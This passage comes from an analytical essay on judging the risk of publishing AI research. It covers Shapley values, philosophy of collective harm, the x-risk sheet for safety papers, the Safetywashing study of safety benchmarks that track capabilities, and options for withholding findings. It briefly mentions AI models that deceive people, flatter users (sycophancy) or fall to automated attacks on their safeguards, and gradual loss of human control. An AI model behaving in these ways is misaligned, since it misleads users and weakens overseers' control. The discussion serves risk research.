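| Marginal risk of each paper | 1% | 0 |
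| Sum of the marginal risks | 10% | 0 |
| Shapley value of each paper | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Sum of the Shapley values | 1% | 1% |

Each marginal risk is correct by itself, because it measures the effect of one paper when the other nine are public. But adding the ten together gives 10% in the first case and 0% in the second, when the actual risk from the papers is 1% in both.

### The Shapley value

The last two rows of the table use a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a total among the people who produced it together. To apply it to papers, imagine them coming out one at a time and note how much each one raises the risk when it appears. Then average over every possible order:

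Shapley value of a paper = average over all orders of (risk just after it appears − risk just before)

One way to divide a risk among ten papers is to average how much each paper adds to it over every order in which they could come out. If the total risk is 1% and an attacker needs all ten papers, the last one adds the whole 1%. Each paper comes last in a tenth of the orders, so its average is 0.1%. If an attacker needs only one paper, the first adds the whole 1%, and each paper's average is again 0.1% because it comes first in a tenth of the orders. The increases add up to the total risk in every order, so the averages do too.

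The shares of responsibility are not always equal. Suppose paper A describes an essential step, and papers B and C describe alternative ways to complete the process. Combining A with either B or C creates a 1% risk.

| Order of publication | Paper that creates the risk |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

Paper A creates the risk in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is about 0.67%, and B and C get about 0.17% each. The marginal risk is 1% for A and zero for B and C, so dividing responsibility by marginal risk would assign none to B and C, even though an attacker has to use one of them.

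This makes the Shapley value useful for sharing responsibility after the fact. For example, if a defence against the attack cost $6 million, the laboratory behind paper A could pay $4 million and the other two $1 million each.

A paper's Shapley value, its share of the joint risk, is a poor guide to whether an author should publish it now. An editor needs to know how much risk the paper would add given what is already public. Suppose an attacker needs ten steps, each described in a different paper, and the ten papers together create a 1% risk. Each paper's Shapley value is 0.1%, but if nine are already public, publishing the tenth creates the whole 1% risk. If the papers instead describe ten alternatives, any one of which is enough, the tenth paper's Shapley value is still 0.1%, but publishing it after the other nine adds no risk.

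The value is also difficult to calculate because it depends on the risk from every possible combination of papers. There are 1,024 combinations of ten papers and more than a million combinations of 20. The value also changes with the number of papers. If researchers published 90 more alternatives to the ten in the second case, each paper's share would fall from 0.1% to 0.01% while the danger stayed the same.

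Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, objects to dividing a result into equal shares, and his objection also applies here. In an example he takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, five people together save 25 lives, although four could have done it. An equal share credits each person with five lives, as would the Shapley value. One of the five might therefore stay with the group instead of leaving to save somebody else, who then dies. Kagan concludes that a person's share of a result does not show what difference that person made.

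### What a group does together

Parfit discussed shares in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Another of the mistakes is to look only at the effects of each act and ignore the combined effects of a set of acts. In one of his examples, a thousand torturers each turn a dial by one notch. The victim cannot feel the difference made by any single notch, but together the notches cause terrible pain.

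In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky quotes the principle Parfit proposed for such cases. Under this principle, an act that harms no one may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, and an act that benefits no one may be what a person ought to do because it belongs to a set that together benefits people.

The invented training paper, which halves the cost of training any neural network, could belong to both kinds of set. Together, efficiency papers may let more people build dangerous models, but they also let more universities do research. Parfit's principle could therefore give the authors a reason to withhold the paper and a reason to publish it. To decide, they would have to know whether efficiency research does more harm than good.

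It is also unclear which acts belong to a set. As Nefsky points out, a torturer could reply that turning one notch makes no difference, so that act is not part of the set that makes a difference. Parfit tried to specify who is in the group, but later admitted that his definitions excluded the acts he wanted to include.

Two other philosophers, Wieland and van Oeveren, suggested counting everyone who adds to whatever causes the outcome, such as the voltage in the torture case. Nefsky (2023) answers in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* with a story about a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. Two passers-by put in $5 and $10 to feed starving hikers, and a third has only a quarter. With or without the quarter, the money buys three bars. The third person would be adding to the money that feeds the hikers, but Nefsky sees no moral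 reason to add the quarter.

A paper that cuts training costs by 0.01% might be useless to an attacker. Belonging to a risky field is therefore weak evidence against a paper unless its own contribution could affect the risk.

### The chance of crossing a threshold

Kagan thinks such contributions usually have some chance of mattering. He defends consequentialism, the view that people should judge acts by their results, and his main example is a shopper who buys a chicken from a butcher. The butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sales. Most purchases change nothing, but as far as the shopper knows, each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 chickens. The expected effect of a purchase is therefore one chicken ordered, the same as if the butcher replaced each bird separately.

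Kagan points out that a purchase makes a difference only if the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, because the butcher orders one crate for every 25 chickens sold. If 67 people each buy a chicken, he orders two crates, and he would still order two if any one of them had stayed at home. Even the 50th customer, who triggers the second order, makes no difference, because the 51st would otherwise have triggered it.

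The same reasoning applies to efficiency research. Suppose every 50 papers make a dangerous model affordable to another group of organisations, and each new group adds a 1% risk of a catastrophe that would kill a million people. Every 50 papers then cause 10,000 expected deaths. If an author doesn't know how close the next threshold is, their paper has a 1 in 50 chance of letting another group afford the model by a given date when it otherwise couldn't, so the paper causes 200 expected deaths.

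The benefits count as well, and without further information about a paper, the verdict on it is the same as the verdict on the whole batch. If 50 efficiency papers also save 5,000 lives through better medical software, each paper saves 100 on average, and Kagan's reasoning counts against publishing it. If they save 20,000 lives, each paper saves 400 on average, and its authors should publish.

In these simple cases, Kagan's method gives the same number as an equal share, although he rejects shares. But his number changes when the author learns more. He imagines a shopper who knows that 66 other people will buy chickens that day. A 67th purchase cannot change the order, so its expected effect on chickens is zero. Learning this would not change the shopper's share of the total.

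Kagan also argues that every case of this kind must contain a threshold. In his version of the torture example, the victim reports no pain when all 1,000 switches are off and great pain when they are all on. If someone asked the victim about pain after turning on each switch, the answer would have to change at some point, so at least one switch must make a difference the victim can feel. Nefsky disputes this. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, agrees that she found serious shortcomings in the argument but says she did not show that its conclusion is false.

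The dispute matters little for the cost of training, because an organisation can either afford to train a given model or not. It could matter more for a gradual loss of human control, where there may be no clear point at which people stop being in charge.

### When the threshold is far away

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, accepts for the sake of argument that there are always thresholds, but denies that people usually know so little about them. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month. A customer who knows Richard's sales record should expect a purchase to have almost no effect on how many shirts he prints, because there is hardly any chance that sales will reach exactly 18,001. A customer who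 reasoned like Kagan's shopper would instead expect each purchase to lead to about one more shirt.

Budolfson thinks meat supply chains work in a similar way, because shops and wholesalers reliably have some surplus that absorbs small changes in demand. The surplus can be small as long as it is reliable. A buyer's chance of making a difference then depends mostly on how far current sales are from the next threshold, and it can be much lower than one divided by the number of buyers.

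Knowing how far groups are from being able to afford a dangerous model could also lower the estimate for the training paper. Suppose the model costs $100 million to train, and the groups most likely to misuse it have no more than $1 million. The paper cuts the cost to $50 million, which they still could not afford.

But efficiency gains accumulate, while Richard sells his leftover shirts to his neighbour as fuel every month, so a purchase in March does not bring April's sales any closer to 18,001. The first halving of training costs still counts when later ones arrive. After seven halvings the model costs about $780,000, and with only six it would cost about $1.56 million. Each of the seven is necessary, as in the first version of the ten-paper example, so the first team cannot excuse itself by saying that the threshold was far away when it published.

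A better excuse is that someone else would have supplied the missing advance. Nefsky's *Climate Change and Individual Obligations* discusses a similar argument by Budolfson about climate change. He argues that if one car journey pushes emissions past a dangerous level, everyone else's emissions would have done so an imperceptible moment later. With efficiency papers the delay could be longer, since another team might take months to make a comparable advance. The paper then adds the risk from those months, unless defenders gain as much time.

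According to Nefsky, a single journey could still matter if world emissions peaked exactly at a threshold, because there would be no later journey to push them over it. Similarly, if governments banned further work on cheaper training just after the cost fell below $1 million, the last paper before the ban would have made a lasting difference, and so would any earlier paper that nobody had time to replace.

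Kagan's argument is better for an author who has no information, but Budolfson is right that authors often have some. A reviewer should therefore ask how far the field is from the nearest dangerous threshold and how soon someone else would make up for a missing paper, and divide the total risk by the number of papers only as a last resort.

Nefsky has another objection to relying on expected effects. She compares a woman who often drives a large car for fun with one who rarely drives and makes a single trip to go hiking. If the two journeys produce the same emissions, their expected harm is the same. If their benefits are also equal, anyone who judges by expected effects and condemns one journey must condemn the other. She finds this too harsh on the hiker. Similarly, a student's only efficiency paper could carry the same expected risk as a company's fiftieth. The difference between their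 records matters for judging the researchers, but much less for a conference deciding about a paper, since an attacker can use either one.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky's own proposal starts from the idea that an act can help bring about an outcome even if it does not make the difference. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, distinguishes causal contributions that make progress towards an outcome from superfluous ones.

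Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out two conditions for an act to be able to help. It must still be possible that the outcome does not happen, at least partly because too few people act, and also possible that it happens, at least partly because enough do. Asker's example is passengers scooping water out of a sinking ship. If infallible pumps will start just in time, scooping is superfluous because the ship will stay afloat anyway. Without the pumps, each bucket could help even if no single bucket saves the ship.

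The training paper meets both conditions if the spread of dangerous models still depends on how many efficiency papers come out. Its authors would then have a moral reason not to publish, even if they could not show that their paper would make a difference. If companies were certain to reach the same low costs with their own methods, the paper would be superfluous and that reason would disappear.

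Nefsky calls these open and closed cases, and she distinguishes closed cases from the question of whether someone should avoid taking part in an inevitable harm. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, George, a chemist, considers a job in chemical weapons research that another candidate will take if he refuses. Many people think George has a strong reason to refuse anyway. An author whose rival will publish the same dangerous method next week is in a similar position. Refusing to publish may be admirable, but it does little to reduce the risk. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), a blog post defending consequentialism, goes further, saying that when everyone else is certain to cause the harm, there is no point in acting alone and the others are at fault.

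Asker argues that Nefsky's account fails the tests she applied to other theories. One test is that a theory should give people a reason to act that minor advantages, such as a little convenience, do not easily outweigh. A reviewer would face a related difficulty, because the account does not specify how much risk a paper adds. It can explain why researchers who write an efficiency paper should take the danger seriously, but the reviewer would still have to weigh a reason of unknown strength against the benefits of publishing.

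### Assessing a whole research programme

A reviewer could avoid some of these problems with a programme-level assessment. This means first estimating the combined risks and benefits of a body of research, such as all public work on cheaper training, and then deciding how to treat the papers within it.

This approach has support from systems safety, which studies how accidents arise from the way whole organisations work as well as from faulty parts. Older methods trace an accident to a root cause that set off a chain of events. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) argue that these methods leave out feedback loops, indirect effects and accidents with several causes, and that it is more useful to ask how various factors contributed.

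An investigator looking for the root cause of a chemical leak might stop at a broken valve. A systems analyst would also ask whether the company had cut maintenance, whether operators had grown used to false alarms, and whether managers had put output ahead of safety, because replacing the valve would fix none of these problems.

Hendrycks and Mazeika use this argument to defend safety researchers, who they think should not have to show that each project directly prevents a particular failure. The same reasoning applies to research that adds risk, but NeurIPS's "direct path" rule for harmful applications leaves out efficiency papers because their effects are indirect. Hendrycks and Mazeika list competitive pressure and the cost of safety features among the contributing factors. Cheaper training could increase competitive pressure by bringing in more competitors, but it could also reduce the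 cost of safety features by making safety tests cheaper.

An assessor of efficiency research would first measure how fast training costs are falling, which is much easier than measuring the effect of one paper. The assessor would then estimate which organisations could soon afford a dangerous model, what defences will exist by then, and what good the research does. Gryphon Scientific took a similar approach in virology when it estimated the pandemic risk from all US gain-of-function research together rather than from each experiment separately.

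Several kinds of organisation could do this work, though each has a limited view:

- A large funder can compare all the projects it pays for, but not those that others fund.
- An AI company can include its unpublished research, but has a commercial interest in the answer.
- A government agency can use secret intelligence about attackers, but may be unable to publish its reasons.
- An international scientific panel can cover many countries, but usually depends on information that others choose to share.

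A conference receives many of the papers that add to a risk, but its ethics reviewers have only a few weeks to read the ones assigned to them. The conference would do better to use someone else's assessment of the combined risk than to attempt its own.

Reviewers would then need a rule for applying the assessor's findings to single papers. Kagan points out that even if a group has a duty to act differently, it is unclear what each member has to do. One answer is to sort papers into classes. Suppose the assessor finds that training costs normally halve every year and that this pace is acceptable. A paper that cuts costs by 2% equals about 11 days of normal progress, so a reviewer could pass it without further study. The training paper equals a whole year of progress, so the reviewer would send it to specialists, who would ask whether another team was close to the same result and whether defenders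 needed the time.

If the assessor found that the normal pace was too dangerous, passing each 2% paper would no longer make sense, because 35 of them would halve the cost. But rejecting them all would block much useful research. The assessor might instead recommend spending more on defences, or slowing only the work that brings dangerous models closest to new users. A reviewer looking at one 2% paper would have no reason to consider either option.

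Programme-level assessments can also add up to the wrong total, because someone has to decide where each programme ends. Suppose a small group can build a dangerous model only if it has cheaper training methods, faster chips and better data, and that the three together create a 1% risk. If three assessors each study one field and take the other two for granted, each will find a marginal risk of 1%, and the sum will be 3%. One assessor would have to study all three fields together to get the total right.

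## The x-risk sheet, a risk form for AI safety papers

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the x-risk sheet, a form with 15 questions that authors can answer about their own paper and attach as an appendix. It is the most developed attempt so far to address existential risk in a statement about a single paper. Unlike a conference checklist, it is for AI safety research, so the people who fill it in already expect their work to reduce risk.

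### The risk equation

The sheet draws on a formula from general risk analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, exposure is the extent to which people or property come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it harms them. In an example from Hendrycks and Mazeika, a company can reduce the risk from leaks at a chemical plant by using safer chemicals (less hazard), building far from towns (less exposure) or giving workers protective clothing (less vulnerability).

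Nobody is supposed to put numbers into this formula. Hendrycks and Mazeika call it "notional", and the multiplication signs mean only that the factors interact. They use it to sort safety research by the factor it reduces:

- **Alignment** reduces the hazard, for example by making a model less inclined to deceive people.
- **Monitoring** reduces exposure, for example by detecting misuse early.
- **Robustness** reduces vulnerability, for example by making a model harder to trick.
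- **Systemic safety**, such as better defences against hackers, can reduce all three.

A longer version of the formula divides the risk by people's ability to cope. If people lose control of a powerful AI system, that ability may be zero, which would make the risk infinite. This conveys why extinction is different from a chemical leak, but it makes the formula useless for comparing existential risks, because a danger with a one in ten chance of happening and one with a one in a billion chance both come out as infinite.

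Hendrycks and Mazeika also describe "nines of reliability", a measure without this problem. If *p* is the probability that nothing goes wrong, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − *p*), so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine means failure is ten times less likely. If the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe fell from 1% to 0.1%, the average wait for one would rise from 100 years to 1,000.

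Even specialists find it hard to put numbers on a risk. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) describes a survey of researchers who had worked on loss of control or related subjects. In the first version, they had to estimate every variable in a breakdown of the risk, and they found it difficult to reason in such detail. A second version required one overall judgement, which was also too demanding, so the final version was somewhere in between. Authors who fill in an x-risk sheet don't have to give any numbers, so they avoid this difficulty, but a funder can't easily tell from two completed sheets which paper reduces risk more.

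### The 15 questions

Questions 1–8 are about the paper's long-term effect on advanced AI, and questions 9–14 are about the balance between safety and capabilities. Question 15 is for clarifications. Authors write answers to seven questions and tick boxes for the other eight.

| Purpose | Questions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explain how the work reduces risk | 1–4: the overall case, direct effects, indirect effects, and a future scenario in which the work helps | Written |
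| Show whether the work is likely to matter | 5–8: fragile results, tasks at which AI could never clearly beat humans, dependence on human reliability, and conflict with competitive pressures | Boxes |
| Argue that safety gains more than capabilities | 9 | Written |
| Describe a way the work could increase risk | 10 | Written |
| Reveal gains in general capabilities | 11–14: ordinary capabilities tasks, general goals such as planning, skills that go with human intelligence, and safety gains that come from better AI | Boxes |
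| Add clarifications | 15 | Written |

A tick is a warning sign. The reason is least obvious for question 6, which is about whether any practical system could ever do much better than humans at the task. If none could, human-level AI would probably solve the problem anyway, so research on it now may achieve little. A tick for question 8 means that the method reduces performance or costs developers money, so companies may not adopt it unless regulators make them.

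The sheet has no total score, and Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that no single answer is decisive. It also gives more attention to the benefits of research than to its dangers. Authors answer question 4 by describing a future in which their research prevents a sudden, large-scale loss of life, but they never have to describe a future in which it causes one. Only question 10 requires them to describe a danger in words.

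### The safety-capabilities balance

Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that making AI systems more intelligent has mixed effects on safety. A more intelligent system can avoid more mistakes, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. Safety research therefore has mixed effects too when it makes models more capable as a side effect, which is called a capabilities externality. For example, researchers can make a model more truthful by teaching it more facts, but this also makes it more capable. For researchers who want a clearer benefit to safety, Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working instead on the model's honesty or on how well it judges its own uncertainty.

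In the proposed test, researchers first measure how much their method improves a safety metric, and then how much it improves general capabilities, such as accuracy at recognising images. They compare the safety improvement with the improvement that ordinary progress would have brought.

Suppose that, among existing image models, each extra point of accuracy comes with an extra half point on a test of spotting unfamiliar inputs. The table shows three hypothetical changes.

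| Change | Accuracy | Safety test | Expected from accuracy alone | Extra safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | +4 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Better detector | 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| New training method | +10 | +8 | +5 | +3 |

The larger model gets a better safety score, but no better than its accuracy would predict. The detector improves only safety. The training method provides as much extra safety as the detector, but it also gives the field a much more capable model. The test can't show whether that is a good trade, because ten points of accuracy and three points of safety are in different units. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise especially cautious researchers to avoid capabilities externalities altogether.

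Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected safety problems do not require such systems, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to improve capabilities. Others say that a well-meaning laboratory has to stay ahead of its rivals. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that nobody can count on keeping a large lead, and that spending the same money on safety research might reduce risk more.

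A method can also do well on the balance but badly on question 8. One of the example sheets covers adversarial training, which makes a neural network harder to fool by training it on inputs designed to fool it. The method reduced accuracy on ordinary images and increased the compute needed for training, so it clearly did not advance capabilities. But for the same reasons, most people who used image classifiers did not adopt it. To do well on the whole sheet, a method has to make AI safer without making it much more or less useful.

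### The sheet for the Jiminy Cricket paper

Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five papers, two of which they helped write. One of these was *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), which tests whether AI agents behave morally in 25 text adventure games. The researchers labelled actions in each game's code as good or bad, so killing a character, for example, counted against the agent. They also developed an "artificial conscience" that reduced immoral behaviour.

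Their main answers were as follows:

- **Benefit (question 1).** The work should help to stop AI systems from pursuing a faulty version of human values. The games offer few chances to seek power, so someone could argue that they are not directly relevant to existential risk, but basic morality is a necessary first step.
- **Scenario (question 4).** An AI system in charge of safety-critical equipment could do massive harm simply because it did not know basic human values.
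- **Balance (question 9).** The games overlap with an existing collection, so they give other researchers little new material for improving capabilities.
- **Danger (question 10).** To run the experiments in a reasonable time, the team modified a Hugging Face software library so that it generated text from the language model GPT-2 more efficiently. The sheet admits that this "contributes to general capabilities research".
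- **Clarification (question 15).** The change was a minor part of the work, and other tools already gave similar speedups, so its marginal impact was low. The team therefore left the box for question 12 empty.

A conference impact statement would probably not have mentioned the faster software, because speeding up text generation is not a harmful application and has little to do with the paper's subject. Question 10 led the researchers to look for a danger in software they had written only to finish their experiments.

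But question 12 is about whether the work improves or facilitates research towards a long list of goals, including efficiency. The literal answer was yes. The researchers left the box empty because they thought the improvement was too small to matter. The sheet sets no threshold, so another team with the same software might have ticked it. A reader who looked only at the boxes would not learn about the speedup.

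The researchers may well have been right that the marginal impact was low, but they did not name the other tools or say how much faster their version was, so a reviewer could not easily check the claim. A reviewer might also wonder why they had to modify the library if other tools would have been enough.

Question 7, on dependence on people, has a similar problem. People had built the games and labelled the data, but the team left this box empty too, because its methods did not rely on anyone once they were running. The question also covers expert supervision, so a stricter author could have ticked it.

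The sheet was also too late to change the research, which had come out the year before. Authors can also avoid the question about dangers (question 10). In the example sheet for a theoretical paper on why AI agents tend to seek power, the answer to it is "N/A".

### How far authors have used it

At least five other papers have included a completed sheet, the latest in February 2024. There may be more, since the sheets are in appendices and easy to miss. Even so, this is very few for a field in which a single conference can receive thousands of submissions a year. At least two of the five have one of the sheet's designers as a co-author.

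Some answers are candid about how the research could increase risk. *The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on training AI with feedback from specialists, is meant to make reinforcement learning from human feedback more capable, as its sheet acknowledges. According to the sheet, further progress of this kind could hasten existential risk and let more people train advanced systems for antisocial purposes. *Representation Engineering* (2023) describes a way to understand and steer a model's behaviour without retraining it. A less obvious danger, listed in its sheet, is that people might worry less about deceptive AI and race harder to build AI systems.

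Other answers are looser, such as those in the sheet for *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023), a conceptual paper. The sheet compares any boost to AI capabilities with the effect of any comprehensive model of society. It adds that bad actors could use the paper's ideas to misdirect AI systems, but that this is close to what already happens by default.

Authors have sometimes had a financial reason to write about existential risk. A NeurIPS workshop offered $50,000 to researchers who adequately explained how their work related to existential risk, according to its announcement, *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*. Entrants had to engage with existing arguments about the risks or how to reduce them. Such a prize rewards a good explanation, whether or not the paper reduces risk.

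Researchers have also used the 2022 paper for its ideas about risk rather than for the x-risk sheet. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from AI, lists the paper as a source.

### A safety story for almost any paper

Critics object that almost any AI paper could be described as reducing existential risk in some way. The chain of reasoning can be long. According to the sheet in *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022), better forecasts could improve institutions' decisions, better decisions could make conflict less likely, and less conflict could slow the use of AI in weapons. Each step is plausible, but if each had a 50% chance of happening, the whole chain would have a 12.5% chance, and the final effect might still be tiny.

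The question on indirect effects makes such stories easy to write. Hendrycks and Mazeika include it because accidents rarely have a single root cause. Their guidance lists more than 25 contributing factors, including documentation, safety culture and the cost of safety features, and an author needs only one of them. The team behind the invented training paper could mention cheaper safety tests and leave out the more capable models that others could now afford.

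If every conference required the sheet, researchers with nothing to say about existential risk would still have to fill it in, and many would treat it as a formality. Those under pressure to look responsible would tend to claim that their work makes AI safer.

Defenders of the sheet reply that researchers already tell funders and colleagues that their work helps with safety, and can change the explanation to suit the listener. A written sheet gives critics a fixed argument to examine, so someone who doubts the forecasting paper's reasoning can point to the step that fails. Defenders also suggest requiring the sheet only from researchers who call their work safety research or want safety funding, so that nobody else has to invent a connection to safety.

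This is a good case for having a sheet rather than none, but it depends on someone reading and challenging the answers. Requiring it only for safety research also means that the researchers who fill it in are the ones with the most to gain from exaggerating.

### Safety benchmarks that track capabilities

Measurements should be harder to manipulate than stories, but only if safety metrics measure something other than capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2024) checked whether common safety benchmarks do. The title refers to presenting improvements in capabilities as improvements in safety.

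The method had three steps:

1. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capabilities, such as mathematics and medical knowledge.
2. They combined these into one capabilities score per model, using the pattern that accounted for most of the variation between models (the first principal component). It explained about 71% of the variation.
3. They calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capabilities. They arranged all the safety scores so that higher meant safer.

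A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low.

| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Long reading passages, for research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
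| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Answers that match human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resistance to automated attacks on a model's safeguards | −28.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Moral behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
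| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capabilities. A company could therefore train a larger model, report better scores on several of these tests and describe the result as progress on safety.

Two metrics for the same property can correlate very differently with accuracy. A well-calibrated model, for example, is right about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. Another metric, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 20.1%. In the test recommended with the x-risk sheet, authors choose the safety metric, so they could pick the Brier score and count ordinary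 gains in accuracy as gains in safety.

A high correlation across different models does not prove that a particular safety paper is about capabilities, because a researcher might make one model more truthful without making it more capable. Ren and colleagues accept that holding the model fixed can help, but say that researchers tend to abandon such controls in later work. The estimates are also imprecise, since with 26 models a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true one between about 0% and 70%. The correlations may also have changed with newer models.

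Ren and colleagues also set out plausible arguments for and against several areas of safety research. The study's other main finding was that such arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks tracked capabilities. This is awkward for the x-risk sheet, which consists mostly of such arguments. Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone who introduces a safety benchmark report its correlation with capabilities. That correlation would be a better answer to question 13 than the present one, in which authors infer the connection from what is known about human intelligence.

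The evidence is more favourable to the Jiminy Cricket paper. Ren and colleagues did not test its games, but they found that more capable models tended to do worse on MACHIAVELLI, a similar benchmark. This supports the claim that moral behaviour in such games is separate from general capabilities and would not have improved by default. It does not show that good behaviour in a game would prevent a catastrophe.

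*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related argument that benchmark performance does not directly measure existential risk. An assessor also has to consider how people will deploy a system, how it could fail or help someone do harm, and what would happen next. The same model is more dangerous, for example, if its owner lets it spend money and act without approval. Greater capability may also strengthen safeguards, so a paper with a large capabilities externality does not necessarily increase risk.

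### Using the sheet for other papers

The three invented papers show how the sheet would work for authors outside safety research. The training paper, which NeurIPS largely exempts from discussing misuse, would get a tick for question 12 because efficiency is on that question's list. The agent paper would get one too, because the list also includes research and recursive self-improvement (an AI system making itself better). The protein paper's risks would be easier to miss. Its model is specialised, so its authors might leave all the boxes on general capabilities empty and mention toxins only if they thought of them for question 10.

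The sheet therefore covers some of the dangers that conference forms leave out, but question 12 is so broad that it would apply to most machine-learning papers. It also lists prediction, classification and supervised learning, which are routine in the field. A paper that made training 0.01% cheaper would get the same tick as one that halved the cost, and the tick would not show whether either paper should be published.

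## Withholding, redacting or restricting dangerous findings

A reviewer who decides that a paper is dangerous still has to recommend what to do with it. The table lists the main options, which authors can combine.

| Option | What it protects | Cost to replication and defence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish in full | Defenders' access to the finding | None | Attackers read it too, and nobody can take it back |
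| Delay | Time to prepare a defence | Other scientists have to wait to check or use the result | Nobody uses the time, or another team publishes first |
| Warn affected parties first | People whose systems have the weakness | Everyone else stays unaware of the danger | No fix exists, or the warning leaks |
| Remove details | The steps that are hardest to work out | Readers cannot repeat the work | Skilled readers fill in the gaps |
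| Restrict data or code to vetted users | The parts that are easiest to misuse | Vetting takes time and excludes some honest researchers | An approved user leaks the files |
| Stop the work | People at risk from accidents as well as misuse | The benefits disappear, including any new defence | Someone else carries on |

Full publication is often right even when a finding has some potential for harm. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points to cryptography, where specialists share their systems openly so that as many people as possible can look for flaws. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is in many cases to ignore it, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms.

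The value of delaying publication depends on what happens during the delay. In the earlier model, an undefended danger adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe each year. Holding back a dangerous method for six months would remove 0.1 percentage points of risk if the defence still arrived on the same date. If another team published the method after one month, the delay would remove only about 0.017 points.

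In software security, researchers normally tell the company that makes the software about a flaw before going public, and they often set a disclosure date to give the company a reason to hurry. Millett (2024), in *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, notes that the US cybersecurity agency may disclose a flaw 45 days after first trying to contact the company, even if no fix is ready. He doubts that such a deadline suits biology, where a fix may take much longer or may be impossible. Even in software, a fix may not reach everyone. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute gives the example of JBoss, a component included in dozens of products, often in a version that nobody had updated or could update.

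Removing details and restricting access both keep part of a paper private, but with restricted access some outsiders can still check that part. Someone must then vet applicants and look after the files for years, which a conference with a few weeks for ethics review cannot easily do.

### Which part of a paper is hazardous

The choice between these options depends partly on what makes the information dangerous. Bostrom calls dangerous specifics, such as a blueprint, a "data hazard", which authors can reduce by leaving the specifics out. In an "idea hazard", the general idea is enough to enable harm. For example, a well-prepared engineer who hears that someone has built a fission bomb may be able to work out the rest. Rivals who see proof that something is possible also learn that the effort is worthwhile. Redacting the method does little about an idea hazard if the result is still in the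 title.

Hiding information can also draw attention to it, because an adversary who notices the concealment may infer that the secret is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. This complicates a proposal by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute to keep a record of papers rejected for their inherent risk. The record would help reviewers decide similar cases consistently, but attackers could use a public version to find dangerous papers.

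Bostrom also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, since people with access to secrets gain status from them. He describes two responses without choosing between them. Society could be more selective about which areas of knowledge it promotes, bringing in outsiders because scholars tend to favour their own fields, or it could keep a firm commitment to free inquiry. He suggests that the strongest reason for this commitment may itself be an information hazard, namely that convenient exceptions could weaken the fragile norm of reporting the truth.

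### When asking for advice spreads the hazard

An author who is unsure whether a result is dangerous would normally ask colleagues. But Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) point out in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that sharing the information may be the very act the author is unsure about. If an author describes a dangerous method to ten colleagues, and each independently has a 2% chance of accidentally revealing it, the chance that at least one does is about 18%.

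The author could describe the danger in general terms, for example by saying that a common safety check has a weakness but not how to exploit it. This is safer, but the adviser may not be able to judge how much the paper adds to what attackers already know. One reasonable compromise is to begin with a general description and give the details to one or two people who need them and have agreed to confidentiality.

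Private advice may also be franker. Bostrom cites a study that found evidence that members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee voiced less dissent after the committee began publishing detailed transcripts. But when advisers review research in private, outsiders cannot check whether they had good reasons for their advice.

### The unilateralist's curse

A finding stays private only if everyone who has discovered it withholds it. Suppose ten groups have discovered the same method, and releasing it would do more harm than good. Each group independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging that release is safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one releases the method is about 40%.

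Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If *p* is each group's chance of error and *N* is the number of groups, then:

chance of release = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

| Groups that could release it | Chance that at least one does, if *p* = 5% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

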